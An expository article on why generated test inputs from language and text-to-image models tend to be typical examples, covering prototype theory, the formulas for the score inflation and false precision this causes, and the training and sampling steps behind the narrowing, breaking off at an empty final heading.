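# Generative models as sources of test inputs, and the bias of prototypical samples

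## Generated test inputs and how typical ones raise a score

Researchers test a machine-learning system by feeding it examples and counting how often it responds correctly. When they lack enough real examples, they can make them with a generative model, or generator. A text-to-image model draws pictures from a written request, and a language model writes text. The system under test may be an image classifier, a reward model, or a single internal quantity of a neural network, such as a neuron, whose behaviour someone has described in words. A reward model scores responses as human raters would, and developers use it to train or judge language models. A probe input is an input that a researcher makes or chooses to see how the system responds, and a probe set is a collection of probe inputs.

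Generators tend to return mostly ordinary examples of whatever the request names. Most systems do better on ordinary examples, so the score on a generated probe set is often too high. The examples also resemble one another, which makes the score look more precise than it is. Both errors are easy to calculate, but the numbers needed are harder to get.

### Why researchers generate probe inputs

The plainest reason to generate test inputs is that some groups have too few real ones. When van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, split a standard table of personal records by race and age, the smallest group, older Black people, had only two test records, too few to estimate a model's accuracy. They trained a generator on the real test records, used it to produce more records for the small groups, and scored the model on those. For groups defined by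 two features at once, the resulting estimates differed from the model's accuracy on a much larger set of real records by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for estimates from the real test records alone.

The generator helped because it learned relations between columns from the whole table and applied them to the small group. A slightly biased probe set can therefore work better than an unbiased one with very few examples. But that generator had learned from the population under test, unlike a general-purpose image or language model.

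Researchers also generate test inputs because collecting a large, representative test set with correct labels is "often unfeasible or extremely onerous" (Riccio and Tonella, 2022, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*). Some tests start from an open-ended description for which no labelled collection exists. For example, an explanation of a neuron might be "wet dogs indoors", and no archive labels its photographs that way. A generator also lets the researcher change one attribute and hold the rest roughly steady, for instance by rewriting the same answer at twice the length. Real collections rarely contain such pairs.

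### Prototypes

The idea of a typical example comes from the psychology of categories. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1978) defines prototypes as the clearest cases of a category, as people judge them. For example, a robin is a prototypical bird and a penguin is not. English speakers can mark the difference by calling a penguin "technically" a bird, which they wouldn't say of a robin.

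People agree strongly in these judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. They also confirm that an item belongs to a category faster when it is typical. The finding most relevant to generated test inputs is that when people list examples, they tend to name typical members first and most often. This held even for artificial categories in which the experimenters had controlled how often people saw each item, so familiarity cannot be the whole cause.

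In earlier experiments, reported in *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) examined why some members of a category count as typical. They had 400 students list the attributes of twenty members of each of six categories. The furniture items, for example, ranged from highly typical ones such as chair to atypical ones such as telephone. The more attributes an item shared with other members of its category, the more typical people had rated it. Typical items also had less in common with rival categories. If a classifier relies on similar attributes, typical examples should be easy for it to classify, though these experiments tested only people.

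Typicality is a matter of degree. Rosch calls the single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" because the experiments record a gradient of judgments. Language models also show such a gradient. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that they generally find typicality effects, which are much stronger in models that take both images and text. Preference training can add a typicality bias, which models learn from human raters who prefer familiar text.

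### Four faults of a probe set

Critics of generated test data often conflate four faults that need different fixes: invalid samples, artefacts of generation, missing kinds of example, and too little variation within a kind.

Validity is whether a generated input is an instance of what its label says. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task's domain, and they ask separately whether it has kept the label the test assigns to it. They ran five test generators on three image tasks and had 220 crowd workers judge the results. Automated checkers accepted 84% of the images, but among valid house-number images, on average only 38% still showed the intended digit. For the generator Sinvad, people accepted 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images had kept their digit. If an image that should show a 5 now shows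 a 1, a classifier that answers "1" is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

How realistic an image looks is separate from whether it shows the right animal. A digitally altered dog can look very odd and still be plainly a dog, and a beautiful photograph can show the wrong animal.

Artefacts are traces that the generation process leaves in an otherwise valid sample, and networks can often easily detect ones that people can't see. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that classifiers learned to separate real images from generated ones, in most cases with over 98% accuracy, even though the generators scored well on FID, a standard measure of image quality. Much of the damage seems to be in fine texture. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on generated pictures and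 tested them on real ones. They tested shape by using depth maps, which discard texture, and tested texture by using a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The shortfall against classifiers trained on real pictures was much smaller for shape than for texture.

A probe set can also consist of valid, clean samples but leave out whole kinds of example, such as a bird set with no penguins. Coverage is how much of a category's real variety the set contains. Extreme lack of coverage is called mode collapse, where a generator's outputs concentrate on a few kinds and miss others. Test theorists use a broader term, "construct underrepresentation", for a test that misses relevant parts of what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers it a central threat in current language-model research,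 where researchers often choose data because it is easily available.

A set of generated inputs can include every kind of thing and still have too little variation within each kind. For example, it may include penguins, but all of them stand upright on ice and face the camera. Naming penguins in the request adds them if they are missing, but doesn't make them more varied. Adamkiewicz and colleagues see signs of such sameness in recent text-to-image models. They used thirteen models, released between 2022 and 2025, to generate training images from bare class names. Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to do worse on real photographs, although the images themselves looked better. The researchers attribute this partly to newer models generating a narrow, attractive range of images. Texture artefacts also contribute to the decline.

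Standard measures cover part of this. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem and colleagues (2020) use a network to describe each image numerically, then define a neighbourhood around each real image. Their coverage score is the fraction of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Their density score counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods. High density with low coverage means that the generated images are concentrated in one part of the range of real images. Older measures were less robust, because a cluster of generated images around a single real outlier was enough to improve their scores.

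However, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that a few generated samples can cover a dense region of real ones, and that adding more there may not change the coverage score. A set can therefore have a perfect coverage score even when its proportions of different kinds of samples are quite wrong, and those proportions matter a great deal for a test score.

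### The error from wrong shares

Suppose that the cases a system meets fall into kinds, numbered k. In real use, kind k makes up a share pₖ of the cases. In the probe set it makes up a share qₖ. The system passes a fraction aₖ of cases of that kind, where a pass is whatever the test counts as success. The true score is then the sum of pₖaₖ over all kinds, the probe set reports the sum of qₖaₖ, and the difference is

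error = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) aₖ

Suppose a system passes 95% of typical cases and 60% of unusual ones. If real use is 60% typical and 40% unusual, its true score is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 60 = 81%. On a generated probe set that is 95% typical, it would score 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60, or about 93%. That is about 12 points too high, even if every sample is valid and free of artefacts.

With two kinds, the sum reduces to the excess share of typical cases times the gap between the two pass rates, which here is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 points. If either factor is zero, there is no error, so even a badly skewed probe set doesn't distort the score of a system that handles penguins as well as robins. The error doesn't depend on the size of the probe set, and adding ten thousand more pictures from the same generator wouldn't reduce it.

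A tilt can also reverse a comparison. Let a second system pass 93% of typical cases and 80% of unusual ones:

| Test cases | Typical share | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 60% | 81% | 88% |
| Generated probe set | 95% | 93% | 92% |

The second system is 7 points better in use but looks slightly worse on the probe set, so someone choosing between them based on the probe set would pick the worse one.

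Reweighting by the real shares removes this error when those shares are known and the probe set has enough cases of each kind. It cannot correct for a kind missing from the probe set, because its pass rate is unmeasured.

### Evidence that typical examples are easier

All of this depends on a real gap between the pass rates. Good evidence for such a gap comes from an experiment that used no generator. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and showed each to at least ten crowd workers, who selected those that belonged to a given category. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it.

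They drew three test sets of 10,000 images from this pool, with ten images per category, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. For the first set they took the images that workers had picked most often, with a mean selection frequency of 0.93. Classifiers scored on average 2.1 points higher on it than on the original ImageNet test images. For the second they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, which gave a mean of 0.85, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original images. For the third they matched the selection frequencies of the original images, with a mean of 0.73, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the originals. Random sampling error for a set of this size is at most about one point either way, so chance cannot produce such differences. The 14-point range across the three sets is as wide as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks they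 tested.

Selection frequency is close to typicality but not identical to it. It records how readily people recognise an image, so a very ordinary dog half hidden behind a sofa may score low. Recht and colleagues could not say which features made the less-picked images harder, but they suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses. Selection frequency also doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because their third set nearly matched the original images on it (0.73 against 0.71) and was still much harder. Comparing the three new sets with each other therefore shows its effect more clearly. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed between the original images and the third set, so the reversal in the table above is possible but not the rule.

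Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured typicality in another way, from the training data. Their atypicality score for an input x is

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y)

where y runs over the classes. An input scores high if it is improbable even for the class that fits it best. For image classifiers they estimated these probabilities from the network's last hidden layer, by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the training examples of each class. For a language model they used the probability that the model itself assigns to the prompt. They then sorted inputs from typical to atypical and computed the accuracy of each group.

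Accuracy fell steadily as inputs became less typical, both for image and text classifiers and for Alpaca 7B, a small language model that sorted film reviews, questions and news items. In tests on unevenly sized classes, accuracy likewise fell from common classes to rare ones. The systems were also more overconfident on atypical inputs, where predictions made with the same confidence were more often wrong. A system's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it is on the cases that a probe set leaves out.

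In this work, "typical" inputs are those similar to the training data, whether or not people would call them typical. The two senses probably overlap for generated inputs, because a generator and a classifier often learn from similar data.

The pattern has exceptions. *Are all training examples equally valuable?* (2013) reported that the visually cleanest examples are easier for classifiers and object detectors, but added that an example's difficulty also depends on the model and the other training examples. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compares whole classes and finds that the ones people select more readily are generally easier for a standard network, though some classes are far off the trend. For instance, people can readily accept the label on a photograph of several objects even when the photograph is hard for a model to learn from.

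The most direct counter-evidence is in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorts the mistakes of many classifiers by cause. Performance on non-prototypical images showed no strong correlation with overall accuracy, unlike every other type of error, which suggests that these images are not inherently hard for all models. However, the paper took its list of these images from earlier manual work on the mistakes of two very strong models, so it left out any odd-looking image that those two had classified correctly. This weakens the result, because leaving out those images could hide an advantage of better models.

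Typical examples are generally easier, by an amount that varies with the system and the task. The 35-point gap in the worked example is only an illustration.

### When generated inputs are harder

The share formula assumes that generated cases of a kind are exactly as hard as real cases of that kind. If the system passes a fraction bₖ of the generated ones instead, the full error is

error = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) aₖ + Σ qₖ (bₖ − aₖ)

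Missing kinds and wrong shares affect the first sum. Invalid samples, artefacts and sameness within a kind affect the second, which can be negative. Suppose artefacts lower the example system's score by 15 points on both kinds of case. Its score on the tilted probe set is then about 78%, close to the true 81%. The two figures are close only because two errors nearly cancel, so a generator without artefacts would give a less accurate score.

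Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, found a case in which generated pictures lowered the score. He collected 1,862 pictures in 17 everyday categories from the text-to-image systems DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, keeping only good-quality pictures that people could recognise. The best of ten classifiers got about 60% of them right, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. Borji could not tell from the results whether the drop came from flaws in the pictures or weak generalisation by the classifiers, but after looking at the pictures he leaned towards weak generalisation.

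Borji collected the pictures from Twitter posts and Google searches, and people tend to post striking images. Drawings and unusual objects were among the common failures. A plain request such as "a squirrel" would probably have produced more typical pictures. Borji also noted the opposite risk, that a generator may score higher on classification accuracy by producing clean but less diverse samples.

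A search for failures makes the score too low for a different reason. The generators in Riccio and Tonella's study alter an input until the classifier gets it wrong, so the probe set is filled with hard cases by design. Such a set can show that a weakness exists but not how often it matters, since the classifier fails on every input in the set. In the worked example, a milder search that only raised the share of unusual cases to 80% would give a score of 67% instead of the true 81%.

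### False precision

Even a probe set with the right shares can mislead about how certain its score is. The usual margin of error assumes independent outcomes. Freiesleben notes that independent sampling of test items is one of the few validity conditions well known in language-model research, but generated examples often violate it. Two hundred pictures of a penguin in the same pose provide little more information than one, because the classifier will tend to pass or fail them together.

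If n outcomes have an average correlation r with one another, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. They are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent outcomes, a number known as the effective sample size. With n = 200 and r = 0.1 it comes to about 10. At a pass rate of 93%, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the value it aims at) grows from about 2 points to about 8. A lead of 5 points over a rival system looks solid with the first figure and means very little with the second.

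Generating more examples hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches 1/r as n grows, where r is the correlation between outcomes. With r = 0.1, even 2,000 pictures are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. A smaller correlation does less harm, but 200 outcomes with r = 0.01 are still equivalent to only about 67 independent ones.

The correlation is easy to overlook because it does not show up within a single batch. Samples drawn from one generator with one prompt can be independent of each other, and their spread then gives a valid margin of error for the score on that generator's output. But any tendencies of the generator and prompt affect the whole batch, and a researcher can see this shared effect only by varying the generator and prompt.

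Van Breugel and colleagues based their error margins on that principle. They trained several generators from different random starts, scored the model on the output of each, and used the spread between the scores as the uncertainty. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test records and contained the true accuracy more often. The spread reflects only the biases that differ between generators. If all of them leave out atypical cases, such as penguins, the scores will be close together but too high.

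## Why language models write typical text

Different language models often give the same typical answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 one-line requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers, usually eight times each. All but one of the requests named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. For 28 of the requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Even when asked to pick any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

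People's answers varied more than the models' did. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had published what American students wrote first when they listed members of a category. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. For example, 14% of the students listed orange as their first fruit, but it was the answer in only 3 of 828 model responses. The comparison is loose because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

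Asking for something unusual adds only limited variety. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, the answers included twelve different fruits, compared with four for the plain request. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, both standard examples of an unusual fruit. A researcher who adds "unusual" to a prompt may therefore get a second set of typical examples.

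Language models write typical text because of how developers build them. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on example answers to instructions, and preference training adjusts it towards responses that raters like. Researchers disagree about how much each stage narrows the output.

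### Pretraining

Base models usually write more varied text than finished assistants, and many researchers have attributed the difference to the later stages of training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) made base models' output less varied by changing only the prompt. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to complete a metaphor beginning "time is", and the completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might begin, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

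Parikh found the same tendency without sampling text, by measuring the probabilities that base models gave to the leading answers in each category, about six in each. The models ranked the census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

Word frequency explains little of this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the vegetables in the census, and potato came up 4 times in 828 answers. If the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have averaged 12% rather than 63%. Rosch similarly found that familiarity could not fully explain which examples people name first. Models may learn from text what people treat as the standard example of a category, but neither study examined how pretraining would teach this. Some recent pretraining collections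 probably contain text from earlier assistants, which makes pretraining harder to separate from the next stage.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can see where its answers change. Parikh ran the census on the stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model gave the panel's most common answer 23% of the time, and after supervised fine-tuning it did so 54% of the time. The later stages barely changed this rate. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the question, since a base model often continues the text in some other way.

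Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates such preferences or only exposes them. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught the format, none of them about the five test topics. The model already favoured one image for four of the topics. They then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained again:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs.
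- When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%.
- When it compared time to a sandwich, or another topic to some other food, the model did not learn the comparison. The model picked up the sandwich only after five to seven copies.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences and does not introduce new ones, which seems too strong. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on requests for a number. Only the tuned versions avoided round numbers, and the base model's choices did not predict which numbers its tuned version would favour. The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after fine-tuning that word was the most common choice, at 14%. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*,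 cite an analysis that traced one model's recurring tales of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Fine-tuning may mostly select among a base model's preferences where these are strong, and add new ones where they are weak.

The content of the training examples matters as much as the training method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The "Think" version was trained on 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written. It lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The "Instruct" version was trained on a broader mix of sources. It lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points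 in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The third version skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. It kept 93% of the variety but was much less accurate.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which a probe set is better without. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct outputs only. On a set of instruction-following prompts, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a real loss of coverage, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming tasks.

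In the Think version's stories, the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting different words would not reveal this narrowing in meaning.

### Preference training and typicality bias

In preference training, raters compare responses, and developers train a reward model on their choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text for its own sake, and that this typicality bias narrows the trained model even if everything else works perfectly. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

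r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's real quality and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, which stands in for how typical the text is. A positive α means that raters give extra credit for typicality. (A further term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.)

Training looks for a distribution π over responses that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. Formally, it maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This problem has a known solution:

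π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The typicality term contributes exp((α/β) log π₀), which is π₀ raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π₀ already there gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and only real quality changes the base model's probabilities. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and the trained model favours the base model's likely answers more strongly than quality justifies. Suppose three answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The quality term is then the same for all three and cancels. With γ = 2, squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row:

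| Power γ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 (α = β) | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 5 (α = 4β) | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

Higher quality can offset the bias, but the difference must be large. Without the bias, the third answer is as likely as the first if its quality term is 2.5 times as large. With γ = 2, its quality term must be 6.25 times as large. The bias therefore has the most effect when many answers are about equally good, as is usually the case with requests for test inputs. For example, thousands of different complaints would satisfy a request for a customer complaint.

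To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second analysis, which used 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

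This is good evidence that α is positive, but some of the measured bias may be a legitimate preference for clarity. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer text is probably more predictable.

The estimate does not determine how large γ is. *Verbalized Sampling* fitted α using the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are equal for a one-token answer. For a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. The sharpening of long responses could therefore be much weaker than the table indicates.

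Measurements of open models consistently show that preference training concentrates their output further, but the size of the effect varies. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning establishes a set of answers and that preference training then concentrates probability within it. Different models also become more alike. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the average distance between the responses of two open model families fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. However, models do not seem to acquire the raters' preference for typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much it favours predictable writing when it judges text.

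### Decoding

Users often try to restore variety by raising the temperature, a setting that divides the log-odds between tokens before the decoder samples one. Instruction-tuned models can favour one option too strongly for this to work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the log-odds in its favour exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve log-odds of 14 to 7, still about 1,100 to one.

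A higher temperature increases invalid text as well as variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 models and found problems with both the shape and the order of their token probabilities. A few valid tokens take most of the probability, and the other valid tokens are in a long tail with many invalid ones. Raising the temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so valid and invalid tokens there both become more likely. Common decoding rules such as top-k and top-p keep the highest-ranked tokens and discard the rest, but valid tokens often rank below invalid ones, and no cut-off can then separate them.

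Small losses also compound over a text. If the cut-off at each of ten steps keeps 80% of valid continuations, only about 11% of valid texts remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how much variety a better rule could recover. They kept only the tokens that a judge model had labelled valid, and did this only for the first two steps. Variety in meaning rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard rule.

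Decoding seems mostly to leave the narrowing in place rather than cause it. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cutting off unlikely tokens at the normal temperature added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from a uniform distribution of numbers. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt, rather than the decoder, to ask for several answers with stated probabilities.

### Missing low answers in a questionnaire

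Narrowing can also affect tests more practical than one-word answers, such as questionnaires. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) checked whether a language model could replace the people who try out new questions for developers. They used 14 questions from a Korean survey about whether respondents could do things on a computer or mobile device without help. Each question had four possible answers, from "not at all" to "very much". The model gpt-oss-120b answered as 1,300 invented people who matched the adult population in age, education, region and sex.

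On the computer questions, 21.5% of the answers from 6,245 real adults were in the lowest category, compared with 0.2% of the model's. On the mobile questions, the figures were 13.7% and 0.3%. Among real adults aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, while no invented respondent in any group did.

The usual check would not have revealed this, because the model's answers had an internal consistency of about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, which made the generated data look highly reliable. A developer who relied on that data would have merged the two lowest answer categories, which would have given a quarter of the real respondents the lowest possible score on the computer questions. The developer would also have added only harder computer questions, although the real population needed easier ones too.

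Typicality is only part of the explanation, because the invented people were also more skilled on average than the real ones. On the mobile questions, the middle half of their scores was almost as spread out as real people's, and the missing variation was mainly at the extremes. Song and Hong tried removing an instruction against stereotyping, reversing the order of the answers, and describing each person's access to and use of devices. None of these changes restored the low scores. Reweighting would hardly help either, because there were almost no low answers to give more weight. The study covers one model and one subject, so the size of the gap may differ on other questionnaires.

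### When models are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse, and that some models give more varied answers than the population they should imitate. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same, or the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The model's collision probability divided by the target population's is above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

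Suppose the target population gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model with the probabilities in the second row of the table has a collision probability of 0.50, so the ratio of the model's collision probability to the population's is 1.3. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a collision probability of 0.33, and the ratio is 0.88.

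To see what decides the direction, let pᵢ be the target's probability for answer i, and let bᵢ be the model's average error on it over repeated training runs. The average gap between the two collision probabilities is then

gap = variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The first two terms cannot be negative, so they can only add to the narrowing. The third is positive if the model puts too much probability on the answers that are common in the target, and negative if it puts too little there. For the model that gives each answer a third, the squared errors add 0.047 and the third term subtracts 0.093, so the model is too varied. A model that starts out concentrated on the population's most common answers tends to be too narrow, while one that starts out spread evenly can be too varied.

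Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys. Before further fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was closest to 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real survey answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, the same models' ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions again moved them towards 1. Some of the two over-dispersed models' variety may come from mistakes, because the comparison included any program that Python could parse, while all the human programs were accepted solutions.

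The gap in collision probability between the target and the model provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that fits its target closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as the target.

These findings are consistent with the narrowing of finished assistants, because supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the source of its training examples. The survey examples came from thousands of people, while those for the Think version of Olmo came from two other models. The findings do not extend to typicality bias, which is a bias in what the raters reward, so more preference data would only teach the model that bias more exactly.

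Fine-tuning on real examples can therefore make a generator more representative, but using only a small number may make it less so. For the model that started closest to the right variety, the ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering. Researchers who use a generator because they lack real examples will rarely have several thousand to train it on.

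## Why text-to-image models draw typical pictures

Image generators had trouble producing varied pictures even before they could draw from text. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones. The first can succeed by making only a few kinds of convincing picture, a failure called mode collapse, for which GANs became notorious. Standard quality scores often missed the problem. A more direct test is to train a classifier only on generated pictures and score it on real ones. Researchers had independently come up with this test at least four times before Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied it to large generators in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced ImageNet's training photographs with pictures from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN. The classifier got 42.7% of real photographs right, compared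 with 73.1% for one trained on real photographs. In four classes, including balloons and spatulas, it got none right. VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator, did much worse than BigGAN-deep on FID, a standard quality score, but a classifier trained on its pictures reached 54.8% accuracy.

The test is limited because poor pictures can lower the score, as missing ones can, and because a generator that had only memorised its training set would score as well as real data.

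### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image models now use diffusion or a close relative of it. In training, developers add random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To draw a new picture, the model works in the other direction:

1. It starts from pure random noise, which a number called the seed determines.
2. The network predicts the noise in the current picture, given the prompt.
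3. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture, then moves to a slightly less noisy version of the current one.
4. It repeats the last two steps, often 25 to 50 times, until no noise remains.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a direction from noise towards a picture instead of the noise itself, but the loop is much the same.

The first few steps of generation remove much of the difference between seeds. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) attribute this to the network being trained to minimize squared error. When the picture is almost all noise, the prediction with the smallest error is close to an average of all the pictures that fit the prompt, and that average is the same for every seed. To test this on Stable Diffusion 3, they averaged the network's activations over the whole picture and compared the averages between seeds.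 The similarity was 0.975 out of 1 in the first steps and 0.756 in the last.

Weakening the shared average in the early steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised its recall from 0.26 to 0.65. Recall is the fraction of real pictures close to at least one generated picture. Precision, the fraction of generated pictures close to real ones, fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The early average therefore seems to cause much of the sameness among the model's pictures.

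### Classifier-free guidance

Left to this loop, a model often draws pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Developers correct this with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that draw from class labels. During training they randomly blank out the label, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Text-to-image models do the same with captions. At each drawing step, the sampler combines the two predictions:

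ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance weight. If w is zero, the sampler uses only the prediction with the prompt. A positive w exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. The result is roughly like drawing a picture x from

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) p(c | x)^w

where p(c | x) measures how clearly the picture implies the prompt. Guidance therefore favours pictures that could hardly show anything else. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of a category share few attributes with rival categories, so these pictures will tend to be typical ones.

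Suppose that without guidance 60% of a model's bird pictures are typical, and that p(c | x) is 0.95 for a typical bird and 0.60 for an unusual one. The second formula then gives these shares:

| Weight w | Setting in most software (1 + w) | Typical share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 6 | 7 | 96% |

The default guidance scale is 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.5 for SANA 1.5, according to Kwon and colleagues. When they prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ImageNet class names, lowering the scale from 7 to 2 raised recall from 0.26 to 0.51 and reduced precision from 0.86 to 0.81. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) likewise reports that variety fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5, although choosing the starting noise more carefully recovered some of it.

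Not all measures give the same result. The Vendi score uses the similarity between pictures in a set to estimate how many distinct ones it contains. When Kwon and colleagues raised the setting from 3 to 10 in Stable Diffusion 3, the score rose from 2.5 to 4.2, while recall stayed below 0.06. The Vendi score doesn't compare the pictures with real ones, so it may count distortions as variety.

### Newer generators, worse training pictures

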